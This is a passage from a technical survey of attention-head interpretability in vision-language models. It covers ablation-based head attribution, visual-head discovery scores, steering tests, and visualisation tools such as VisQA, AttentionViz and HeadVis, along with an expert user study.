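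In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score in 80% of cases. Kim and colleagues suspected that many heads share the work and that others compensate when one is missing. They therefore switched off many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

The vector *x* has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each ablated one. The score $\pi$ is 1 when all heads are intact and 0 when all are ablated. Each coefficient in $\theta$ estimates how much one head contributes, averaged over many states of the other heads. Kim and colleagues call this head attribution.

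A small example shows why this helps. Suppose heads A and B can both pass on the information that the picture shows a dog, and either is enough:

| Head A | Head B | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | ablated | 1 |
| ablated | intact | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 |

Ablating only A or only B doesn't change the score, so both heads would look useless. In the regression, the average score is 1 with A intact and 0.5 with A ablated, so A's coefficient is 0.5, as is B's. The linear model predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both heads are intact, but its coefficients show that both matter.

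On the real models, the linear fit explained on average more than 77% of the variance in the score. Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking by ablating all heads and restoring them in order of importance until the score exceeded 0.8, which shows how few heads are sufficient. They also ablated heads from the intact model in the same order and counted how many it took for the score to fall below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads in both tests than random choice, image attention or single-head ablation.

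The second number was much larger than the first, and the gap grew with model size. In the example, too, either head alone can produce "dog", so the answer fails only when both are removed. If a user of an interactive tool prunes a head and the answer doesn't change, that is therefore only weak evidence that the head played no part.

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and how much attention it puts on the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Overviews that colour heads by their average image attention, such as those for LLaVA described earlier, would draw users to these heads first.

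However, this result may partly reflect how the researchers measured attention. They averaged it over all the text tokens, about 20 in their prompt. When they blocked image information separately for each token, most of the effect came from pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the model's turn, and from the colon after it. Letting only these few tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the score in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average mostly reflects tokens that hardly matter for the answer, so attention from these few tokens might better predict a head's importance.

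Attention weights also indicated the contribution of image tokens better than that of heads. When Kim and colleagues attributed the score to individual image tokens, the coefficients correlated at 0.70 with attention weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many tokens with high attention still contributed little, and a few background patches contributed a lot, perhaps because the vision encoder stores information about the whole image there.

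The coefficients changed little when the prompt was reworded. Nine other prompts for the same task gave coefficients with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical proportions. The model also relied on similar heads for similar objects, even when the objects differed in size and position. These results only cover naming one main object, and comparing a knife's position with the frame may require other heads.

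The method is also slow. A plain regression on the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,025 unknowns, so it needs at least 1,025 runs. At two seconds a run, that takes 34 minutes for one photograph.

### Ranking heads by what they write

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) rank heads by how much each one specialises in a concept, such as colour. A language model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with the final hidden state. The researchers approximate a head's outputs over a whole dataset by combining a few of these vectors. To score a head for colour, they use only the vectors of colour words and measure the share of the variance in the head's outputs that the combination reproduces.

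If a single output of a head is the vector (3, 4) and the only permitted word has the direction (1, 0), the best approximation is (3, 0), which reproduces 9 of the 25 units of squared length, or 36%. The actual method chooses word vectors one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what remains unexplained across all samples.

In the text-only model Mistral-7B, the five best words for one head were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". Another head yielded names of months. A user learns much more from these words than from a k-number, because the words describe what the head passes on.

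To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the chosen heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on quiz questions whose answer was a country, with a smaller reduction on other questions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, changing "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater", for example. The captions still kept more than 80% of their score for agreement with human descriptions. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 raised the number of colour words by more than 60%.

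Basile and colleagues compared each selection with ten sets of layer-matched random heads, which contain the same number of heads from each layer but none of the selected ones. Matching by layer matters because the answer is more sensitive to disturbances in some layers than in others. Heads selected from a sensitive layer would look important compared with heads from other layers, even if other heads in the same layer had the same effect. In the captions, random heads had far less effect on the concept words than the selected heads did.

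Reversing a head's sign is a stronger intervention than removing the head. Suppose a colour word needs a score of at least 2.5 to appear in the caption, one head contributes 1 and the others together contribute 3. Without the head, the score is 3 and the word still appears. With the sign reversed, the score is 2 and the word disappears. The experiment shows that a few heads can control the use of colour words, but not that the model depends on those heads. It also doesn't show whether the model still encoded the sweater's colour as pink. Asking the model "What color is the sweater?" would test this more directly.

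### Attention sinks and relevant regions

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, much of the weight often goes to attention sinks. A sink can receive most of a head's weight and still contribute almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is small. Kim and colleagues mention sinks as one reason image tokens with high attention can be unimportant.

One might therefore measure attention around the objects the question is about. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) linked two image patches whenever the attention score between them was at least 0.1. The share of links that belonged to question-relevant regions was 13.1% when the model answered correctly and 4.2% when it answered incorrectly.

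The difference is large but correlational. Larger objects are easier to recognise and also cover more patches. If links were spread evenly over the image, an object covering 13% of it would have about 13% of the links, and one covering 4% about 4%. Unless the comparison corrects for size, questions about larger objects could produce the same difference without any change in how the model attends. A clear view of the object might also increase both the links and the accuracy, without the links causing the correct answer.

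Xi and colleagues also replaced the attention scores in selected layers and heads with random noise. The next table shows accuracy before and after this change on three of their benchmarks.

| Model | POPE (is an object present?) | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | MathVista (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 86.5% → 87.5% | 65.8% → 66.5% | 63.3% → 62.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 47.7% → 47.6% | 21.9% → 22.9% |

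The model evidently didn't need the learned attention pattern in these heads. But Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by trying different options, and the choice mattered. On one set of questions, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 90.5% when they replaced the attention scores in one group of heads and 83.6% when they replaced those in another. Like VisQA's pruning, this intervention leaves the value vectors in place, so it doesn't test whether the model needs the heads' output.

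### Twelve ways to find visual heads

Several groups have published sets of heads that supposedly connect text with the image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) point out in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that the groups found most of these sets by ranking heads with an attention score, but tested them differently. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) described "visual heads" by their attention patterns. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of ablating their top-ranked "CoRe heads" with that of ablating lower-ranked ones.

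*Gaze Heads* (2026) found its heads by tracking panels in comic strips, then forced them to attend to a chosen panel. The model's description followed the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. In the released code, another language model judged which panel each description matched and had to name one even if none fitted. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) prevented their "visual retrieval heads" from attending to the image and measured how much performance fell. Each study compared its heads with a single random set of heads.

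Kadir and Sonntag applied both tests to the same heads, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads. On each example, a head's score is the average attention from a chosen set of tokens *Q* to the image tokens *T* of a target region, and the ranking uses the mean of this score over all examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T}\sum_{i \in Q}\alpha_{ij}}{|Q|}$$

They varied three choices that this formula leaves open. The request either gave the position of a panel ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or described an object ("Find the truck."). The attention came from the last token of the prompt, the question tokens or the tokens of the generated answer. The six-panel strips contained either comics or photographs. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways of scoring heads, and each produced a set of the 100 highest-scoring heads.

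The choice of tokens can greatly change a head's score. Suppose a head's attention weight on the truck's region is 0.01 from "Find", 0.01 from "the", 0.30 from "truck", 0.04 from the full stop and 0.01 from the last token of the prompt. Averaging over the four question tokens gives a score of 0.09, while using only the last token of the prompt gives 0.01. The head attends to the truck mainly from the word "truck", so a ranking based on the last token would miss this head.

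| What changed between two rankings | Heads in common, out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (median) | 78–91 |
| Position or description | 55 (median) | 35–79 |
| Tokens whose attention is read | 49 (median) | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so even the lowest figures are well above chance. The median of 49 combines two different results. For requests that describe an object, the sets from question tokens and answer tokens shared 70 to 79 heads, while every comparison with the last token of the prompt gave only 36 to 51. *Gaze Heads* uses the attention of this last token, which seems to be the exception.

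The type of request also mattered much less when Kadir and Sonntag read the question tokens instead of the last token. Requests by position and by description shared 73 to 79 heads for the question tokens, compared with 35 to 37 for the last token.

### Masking the heads

The masking test measures necessity, or how much the model relies on a set of heads to use the image. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the 100 heads from attending to the image and asked the model which of four objects a photograph showed. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the four. The necessity score is the drop this blocking caused in the probability of the answer labelled correct with the first photograph, minus the drop with the second.

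For the heads found from question tokens in photographs with requests such as "Find the truck.", a second run of the test gave these averages over 400 questions:

| | Probability before masking | After masking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the object | 0.995 | 0.883 | 0.112 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0.217 | 0.230 | −0.013 |
| Difference (necessity) | | | 0.125 |

Without these 100 heads, about 9% of the total, the model still gave the correct answer an average probability of 88%. They are necessary only in that the model does somewhat worse without them. Most of the remaining ability must come from other heads.

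For every set of heads, Kadir and Sonntag also masked at least 20 random sets matched by layer. The next table gives the scores for both image collections. The last column comes from a stricter test with a grid of four photographs. They hid only one photograph from the heads and compared the effect of hiding the relevant photograph with that of hiding another. The highest possible score in that test is 0.716.

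| Request | Tokens read | Necessity, comics / photographs | One photograph hidden, comics / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.194 / 0.222 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.226 / 0.268 |
| Description | Last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | 0.005 / 0.007 |
| Description | Question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.381 / 0.333 |
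| Description | Answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.247 / 0.181 |

In the main test, all four sets of heads selected from question tokens had a larger effect than all of their random sets, while none of the four from the last token did. For the two sets with described objects, Kadir and Sonntag ran 250 random sets each. Masking the selected heads caused a loss of 11 to 13 percentage points, which was 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average. These distances are large mainly because masking random heads had almost no effect, so the standard deviation was only 0.007.

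Only these two of the twelve sets remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other ten may still be necessary, because with 20 random sets the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after such a correction, however large the effect is.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether general damage to the model could produce the effect. They masked heads that attend mostly to the first token of the prompt (a typical attention sink), heads that attend mostly to text, three whole layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None of these interventions scored above 0.025. The sink heads also mattered little for text. On questions the model could answer without the image, blocking these heads' attention to text lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.012, compared with 0.415 for the heads that attend mostly to text.

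The 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that image attention is a poor guide to a head's importance. However, Kadir and Sonntag measured this attention at the last token of the prompt, where it seems to be least informative.

The two papers appear to disagree about where image information enters the text. Kim and colleagues found that it went mainly to the markers at the end of the prompt and hardly to the question. Kadir and Sonntag found the full effect when they masked the heads only for the text between the image and the last token, and no effect when they masked them only for the last token. But that text includes the chat-format markers as well as the question and options, so it may contain the tokens that Kim and colleagues identified. The papers still differ on the last token, but they also used different models and tasks.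 A multiple-choice question names the possible objects in advance, so the model can compare the image with each name before it reaches the end.

The necessity of a set also can't always be attributed to individual heads. For the two strongest rankings, the top 20 heads scored 0.036 and 0.015, and the top 60 scored 0.041 and 0.029, but the top 100 scored 0.116 and 0.126. Small groups of heads from the necessary sets often had no detectable effect, so a display that tests heads one by one would show them as unimportant.

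The result for described objects and question tokens also held in two other models, but the effect was smaller (0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B). In Qwen2-VL-7B, one set of heads from the last token was also slightly necessary. In a broader test on five more models, heads from question and answer tokens always had a larger effect than a random set, but each comparison used only one random set.

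### Steering the heads

The steering test measures steerability, which is how much the answer changes when a set of heads is forced to attend to a chosen region. Kadir and Sonntag placed four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question. They steered the heads once towards the correct photograph and once towards a wrong one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, the steerability is 0.15. Because both runs force the same heads to attend to a single photograph, side effects that don't depend on which photograph is chosen cancel out.

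No selected set steered the model better than its layer-matched random heads. The set with the highest necessity had a steerability of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them can establish little. Two sets selected from the last token pushed the model away from the photograph they were forced to attend to.

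This result applies to very strong steering. To steer a head, Kadir and Sonntag added a number β to its attention scores for the chosen region and subtracted β from its scores for the rest of the image. They set β to 10,000, the default in *Gaze Heads*. Since the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, this puts practically all of the head's attention on the region and leaves almost none for the text. With β = 3, the region's weight before normalisation would grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and the text's weight would stay the same.

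The next table shows the effect on two invented heads that spread their image attention evenly over four photographs. One head puts 5% of its attention on the images, which is typical of the random set, and the other puts 17%, which is typical of the selected set.

| Share of attention on the image | On the chosen photograph before steering | With β = 3 | With β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 21% | 100% |
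| 17% | 4% | 51% | 100% |

Mild steering moves the second head much further, while extreme steering makes the two the same. This may explain the results of a small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag. With β = 3, the two most necessary sets had steerabilities of 0.87 and 0.79, well above all five of their random sets. The *Gaze Heads* method also beat its random sets on comics but not on photographs, although both sets put about 18% of their attention on the image, so the amount of image attention can't be the whole explanation. With only five random sets, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/6, so the pilot suggests, but can't establish, that the selected heads are special under mild steering.

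### What an importance display would need

An interactive tool could start with a gradient for every head, since one backward pass provides them all. It would have to calculate them from the score of the model's answer minus the score of an alternative, such as "yes" minus "no". If the tool flattens attention as VisQA does, the gradient should describe the same change. One can mix the head's own map *A* with the uniform map *U* in the proportion

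$$A(\xi) = \xi A + (1-\xi)\,U$$

and take the gradient with respect to ξ at ξ = 1. The result estimates the effect of pruning the head in VisQA, whereas Michel and colleagues' score estimates the effect of removing its output.

The experts wanted to show importance by size, but VisQA's head filter already shrinks heads that don't match the user's search. A bar beside each rectangle could show importance instead, pointing one way for heads that support the answer and the other way for heads that oppose it. Colour could still show focus, so the user would notice diffuse but important heads, which are easy to overlook in the present overview.

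Because gradients miss heads that can replace each other, the tool would also have to test groups. After the user selects several heads, it could prune them together, prune layer-matched random groups for comparison, and plot the selected group as a dot among the random results. Testing the selected group and 20 random groups at two seconds a run would take about 42 seconds. Jaunet and colleagues' test of 19 heads lacked such a comparison.

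This control isn't always possible in the small LXMERT variant, because each block has only four heads. If the user selects three of them, only one is left to choose from. When Jaunet and colleagues pruned all four heads of a layer in the example with the shorts, no layer-matched control existed. The full model has 12 heads in a block, which allows many more comparisons.

Noise also has to be estimated for each instance. In Kadir and Sonntag's test with unrelated photographs, masking barely changed the average probability, but for most of the sets it moved the probability for individual questions by 0.14 to 0.21 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. A shift of 0.15 after pruning could therefore look like evidence of importance even if the picture contains nothing relevant to the question. The tool could run the same pruning on a few other pictures and show those shifts beside the one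 for the user's picture.

Finally, the user has to know whether the question requires the image. On one set of visual mathematics problems, Kadir and Sonntag's model answered 82.5% correctly with the pictures and 85% with a blank grey image. Masking visual heads on such questions may change nothing because the model answers them from the text. The user can check for this before examining any heads by running the model with a blank image, which takes two seconds.

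## Looking at one head across many inputs

Ablation can show how much a head matters but not what it does. To identify a head's function, the user has to see what it attends to in many instances, because its attention in a single instance usually fits several descriptions.

In VisQA's train example, one language-to-vision head connected the blue train with "blue" but not with "red". This result fits a head that matches colours, but it also fits other functions. The table lists three possibilities, and how strongly each would make a region with a blue metal train attend to a given word.

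| Possible function | "blue" in "Is the train blue?" | "red" in "Is the train red?" | "metal" in "Is the train metal?" | "train" in "Is this a train?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches colours | strongly | weakly | weakly | weakly |
| Matches any attribute | strongly | weakly | strongly | weakly |
| Matches any word that describes the region | strongly | weakly | strongly | strongly |

Jaunet and colleagues report only the first two questions, and all three functions predict the same result for those. A user could type the other two into VisQA, but would also need to try other photographs and questions that don't mention colour. Each region has to attend to some word even when the question contains no colour word, and what the head does then is also part of its function.

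### VisQA's head statistics

When the user selects a head, VisQA shows three charts along with the attention map. One plots the distribution of the head's k-number over about 1,500 instances, with a red bar marking the current instance, so the user can see whether the head is unusually focused or behaving normally. The other two are stacked bar charts that split the k-numbers by the operations in GQA's annotations, such as "select" or "query". Each bar's length shows how many questions use that operation.

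Jaunet and colleagues consider a head useless if its k-number is high in nearly all instances, because a plain average could replace its attention, though later layers may still depend on that average. They interpret a constantly low k-number as a sign that the head conveys key information, but a head that always attends to the question mark would also have one.

A head whose distribution has two peaks is called a "bimorph" head, and is sharply focused only in some instances. This suggests a specialised function, and the bar charts may show which questions trigger it. Suppose that 300 of the 1,500 questions are about colour, and that a head is focused in 270 of these and in 240 of the other 1,200. The head is then focused for 90% of the colour questions but only 20% of the others. The name "colour head" would still describe only about half of its focused behaviour, because 240 of the 510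 instances in which it is focused (47%) have nothing to do with colour.

Question length can also make the k-numbers of a language-to-vision head differ between operations. If every region attends to exactly one word, the k-number is 14% for a question with 7 tokens and 8% for one with 13, and VisQA gives these values different colours. A head that behaves the same way on every question could therefore seem to respond to an operation that mainly occurs in long questions. Vision-to-language heads don't have this problem because there are always 36 regions.

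A head's statistics and its behaviour on a single input can suggest different functions. Kervadec and colleagues examined the first head of the second vision-to-language layer in the annotated-input model. Statistically, it responds to questions that verify a colour or another attribute, which suggests that it checks attributes. But in the question about whether a fork is to the right or the left of a bowl, it attended to the fork, which suggests that it finds objects. Both could be true if the head finds the object that the question is about, which is useful for checking its colour as well as its position.

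The k-number can't settle this because it doesn't record which tokens received the attention. Most of the experts who tried VisQA found the statistics the least useful view and asked for a way to jump to other instances where the selected head had a similar attention distribution.

### Queries and keys in one space

AttentionViz shows which kinds of tokens attend to each other in a head. It draws one scatter plot per head, in which every token from a sample of inputs appears twice, once as a query and once as a key. The attention score is based on the dot product of a query and a key, so if all the vectors had the same length, a query would attend most strongly to the keys closest to it.

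Real queries and keys can differ greatly in length and lie far apart, so Yeh and colleagues adjust them in two ways that leave the attention weights unchanged. They add the same vector *v* to every key, which lets them move the keys until the two groups have the same centre. They also multiply all queries by a number *c* and divide all keys by it:

$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v, \qquad (c\,q)\cdot\frac{k_j}{c} = q\cdot k_j$$

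The added term $q\cdot v$ is the same for every key, so it cancels out in the softmax. For example, the query (1, 2) has dot products of 3 and 2 with the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1). If *v* is (−1, 1), the keys become (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and the dot products rise to 4 and 3. The difference is still 1, so the weights don't change. Yeh and colleagues choose *c* so that distance follows the dot product as closely as possible, especially for pairs that are close together.

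After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for the text model BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. For the two versions of the image model ViT, it was −0.87 and −0.88. These figures apparently refer to the original vectors of 64 numbers. AttentionViz then flattens them into two or three dimensions with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, which adds distortion. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed was sceptical for this reason and asked how to know whether such a plot could be trusted.

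A plot also places tokens from different inputs next to each other, although the model never compares them. When a query from one sentence is close to a key from another, the head would probably connect the two if they occurred together, but the key's weight would still depend on the other tokens in the sentence.

The user can view the plots of all 144 heads in a grid and search for a word to see where it appears in each. In BERT's third layer, several plots are spirals. When Yeh and colleagues coloured the points by position, they saw that one spiral followed the order of the words. They used attention maps of single sentences to confirm that each token in this head attends to the next. In other heads, the queries and keys of the same word overlap, and tokens attend mostly to themselves and their repetitions. Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2 put most of their attention on the first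 token, which serves as an attention sink. The user can hide this token to see the remaining pattern.

The shapes were highly consistent across the text datasets, except that some later heads in BERT formed layered bands only on a dataset that requires comparing the meaning of two sentences. These heads attended most to the beginning, middle and end of the text. A sample of ordinary sentences would not have revealed this behaviour, so the patterns visible across many inputs still depend on which inputs are included.

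Yeh and colleagues gave ViT artificial images with gradients of colour and brightness, and found one head that groups colourful patches by hue and another that groups black-and-white patches by brightness. Both heads grouped similar patches regardless of their position in the image. These images contain only colour and brightness, so they can't show what the two heads do with objects or textures. With images of wave patterns, the researchers found a head that arranges patches by the frequency and angle of the pattern. One would have to compare a head's behaviour on both sets of images to find out whether it has only one of these functions. An expert in vision science suggested also testing whether vertical stripes produce the same attention on a zebra as on an umbrella.

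The samples are small, particularly for images. AttentionViz shows 200 sentences per text dataset, but only ten images for one version of ViT and four for the other, so it can easily miss a function that the model rarely uses.

Yeh and colleagues say the method can be adapted to attention between two kinds of input by changing how it adjusts the vectors. For the head in the train example, the queries would be image regions and the keys words. If the head matches colours, blue regions should lie near the word "blue" whether they show trains, shirts or cars.

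### From a scatter plot to learned features

HeadVis, which shows how heads behave on text, opens with a scatter plot of heads. The user chooses the axes from properties such as layer, attention entropy, or induction score. When text repeats, an induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, which helps the model continue the repetition. The induction score is the average attention weight on such pairs of tokens. Lin and Chanin sorted the 192 heads of the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B by this score and quickly found a head that helps the model repeat the species name "Glenea anticepunctata".

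The user then reads passages in which the head is active. Luger and colleagues' published code sorts the passages into ten groups by the strength of the head's attention, so the user can also inspect weak examples. These are useful because a head may have one function that produces very strong attention and another that produces only moderate attention. The calculation of maximum attention leaves out the first token, which would otherwise hide much of the attention to other tokens.

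HeadVis also projects the head's activations for the token pairs with the strongest output. The projection includes the queries and keys and, unlike AttentionViz, the information that the head passes on. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have several functions.

To explain a single attention weight, the tool uses features. A feature is a direction in the model's hidden vectors that a separately trained network has learned to detect, and it is typically active for a recognisable kind of content. If the vector of token *i* is approximately a sum of feature directions $u_a$ with activations $f_a(i)$, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

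$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,\frac{(W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b)}{\sqrt d}$$

If the two features in a pair have activations of 3 and 2 and the fraction is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. HeadVis lists the pairs that contribute most.

Luger and colleagues noticed a head that, in a poem, attends from the second part of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention map doesn't explain this connection. The strongest pair of features combined an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head had matched the rhyme and passed on the information that a line break comes next. This kind of analysis requires a trained set of features (theirs has 10 million), so VisQA would need one for LXMERT to offer the same view.

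### Heads that do more than their name suggests

Earlier research called one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 a line width head because it helps the model track line length. Luger and colleagues found that the head does three unrelated things across a broad sample of text.

| Content | How the tokenizer splits it | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1776 becomes "1" and "776" | Attends from "776" to "1" |
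| Long words | "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability" | Attends from "ability" to "interpret" |
| Line breaks | – | Attends from one line break to an earlier one |

Projections of the queries, keys and outputs all separated these behaviours into distinct clusters. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head has three functions, but they treat the projections only as a source of hypotheses. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original.

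When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head showed strong attention only for 1000 to 1986. The examples had suggested that it covers all years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in the same way. Neither the attention maps nor the features had indicated the cutoff at 1986.

A head's name can also be too narrow. Another head was known for selecting the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, yet its strongest examples in ordinary text contained no such questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Feature analysis found similar behaviour when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue. The head attends from the point where the model is about to output something to the earlier content that the model has marked as relevant, and copies that content. Luger and colleagues think this is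 probably one general function, but they have examined only a few examples.

### When the tokens don't explain the attention

The fourth head in their study mostly connects places and people, but in a way that is hard to guess. In a list of European countries that also included Zambia, "Europe" attended to "Zambia". The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

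The head's queries and keys explain this result. In the model's hidden vectors, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's projections, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while the similarity for foreign cities is close to zero. The head thus suppresses attention between related items, such as a country and its cities.

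In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the passage, and had written features related to Zambia into the vector of "a". The later head responded to these features rather than to the word itself. This is an example of composition, in which one head uses information that another has written.

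To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. With "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head suppresses attention between Zambia and the Zambian features. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries doesn't fully explain why "Ivory" attended so strongly to "a". Another useful test would be to switch off the earlier head and see whether the attention disappears.

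### Naming a colour head in VQA

These cases suggest several ways the label "the colour head" could be wrong for the head in the train example. The head might match colours in some questions and do something unrelated in others, like the line width head. Or colour might be only one of the attributes it matches, just as multiple choice was only one use of the answer selection head. To check, the user would need to see both its strongest and its weaker connections in many instances, including questions without a colour word. VisQA's statistics only show how spread out the head's attention was in those instances.

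Composition is a particular concern because the head is in the second cross-modal layer, so information has already passed between words and regions. The vector for "blue" may contain information about the train, and a region's vector may contain information about objects outside its box. A connection that looks pointless could therefore be useful, and the obvious explanation for a sensible-looking one could be wrong.

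In VisQA's hair-dryer example, one expert noticed that some heads strongly associated a region labelled "hand" with "is", the question mark and the CLS and SEP tokens. Jaunet and colleagues report that the expert took this to mean the model had correctly transferred the context of the question. Earlier heads could have written such context into these tokens, as in the Zambia example. But question marks and special tokens are also typical attention sinks, and an attention map looks the same in both cases.

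Researchers have not yet shown that the HeadVis findings hold for vision-and-language models. Neuronpedia's collection includes Gemma-3-27B-IT, which accepts images, but Lin and Chanin generated all the data from a text corpus. LXMERT is also much smaller and built differently, so it is unknown how often its heads combine several functions. Until someone examines this, it is safer to name a head's behaviour together with the inputs that support it, for example "attends to matching colour words in questions about trains".

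### Tracing features instead of heads

A head may not be the best unit for explaining a model. If one head has three functions, a display of the whole head mixes them. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, none of which would look meaningful alone. They know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use features as the unit of analysis instead. They studied Gemma-3-4B-it, a large vision-language model that turns each image into 256 tokens. For every layer, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's feed-forward part but uses only 48 active features per token. They then calculated how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.4 to a later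 feature contributes 0.8 to it. These contributions form a graph from the image to the answer, in which people group similar features by hand.

For an image of a hand with six fingers, the model answered that there were five. The graph contained a direct route from the image to the answer "5" through a visual feature for hands and the number five. Yang, Xiong and colleagues found no feature for six in the graph, although in another example they had seen features that respond to groups of three objects. The model seems to have answered from what hands usually look like, which resembles a shortcut. They suspect that the vision encoder may not have represented the sixth finger clearly enough, much as LXMERT's object detector missed the knife.

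They also tested features by changing them. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars, and activated those for Earth. The output changed to match Earth. They ran these tests on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward parts, so the results may not fully apply to the original model.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for image captions, where words that describe visible content, such as nouns and adjectives, depended on a small number of image regions. This kind of graph could show which region supplied the colour named in an answer, even if the information passed through several heads.

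However, the method of Yang, Xiong and colleagues still relies on attention. They hold all attention weights at the values from the current run when calculating the contributions, so the graph can show that information about an object reached a word, but not why a head attended to that object. They also use attention maps from the vision encoder to work out what an image feature responds to, and report that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region. A graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, and finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to takes another 20 GPU hours.

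## What expert users could judge with the tool

Most of the interpretations described so far come from people who built the tools or the models. To find out what others could learn from VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues recruited six experts who had built deep neural networks but had not worked on the project.

### The VisQA study

Each expert took part in a remote session that lasted two hours on average. After a step-by-step introduction to the tool, the expert examined six instances with the transferred model, which had first learned from human annotations. Jaunet and colleagues had balanced the instances between right and wrong answers and between frequent and rare ones. They also balanced them by whether the model seemed to them, when they inspected it with VisQA, to use a shortcut.

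Experts used the tool with the model's output hidden and predicted whether the model would be correct, what it would answer, and whether it would reason or use a shortcut. They explained their thinking aloud. Their predictions were right in 75% of cases for correctness, 61% for the answer and 75% for shortcuts.

The paper calls the last figure "precision", which normally means the share of suspected shortcuts that were real ones. But Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, his doctoral thesis, lists each expert's scores and calls them accuracy. Converted to counts out of six, they are:

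| Expert | Correct or wrong | Which answer | Shortcut or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 27 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

The thesis gives the first expert's correctness score as 0.6, which isn't possible with six instances. The score was most likely four out of six (0.67), because that brings the total to exactly 75%.

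Five of the six experts scored one point lower on predicting the model's answer than on predicting whether it would be correct. An expert who rightly expects a correct answer can usually find that answer in the picture, and one who rightly expects an error on a yes-or-no question also knows the model's answer. The lost points therefore probably come from open questions on which the experts foresaw an error but not the specific wrong answer. A single question could account for all five lost points. The hair-dryer question is a good candidate, since few people would guess that the model would answer "remote-control".

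### How much 36 judgements can show

If the 36 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 27 would run from about 59% to 86%. Someone guessing with a 50% chance of success would score 27 or more about once in 500 attempts. For the 22 correctly predicted answers, the interval is 45% to 75%. The chance level for these predictions is unclear, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but far less often on an open one.

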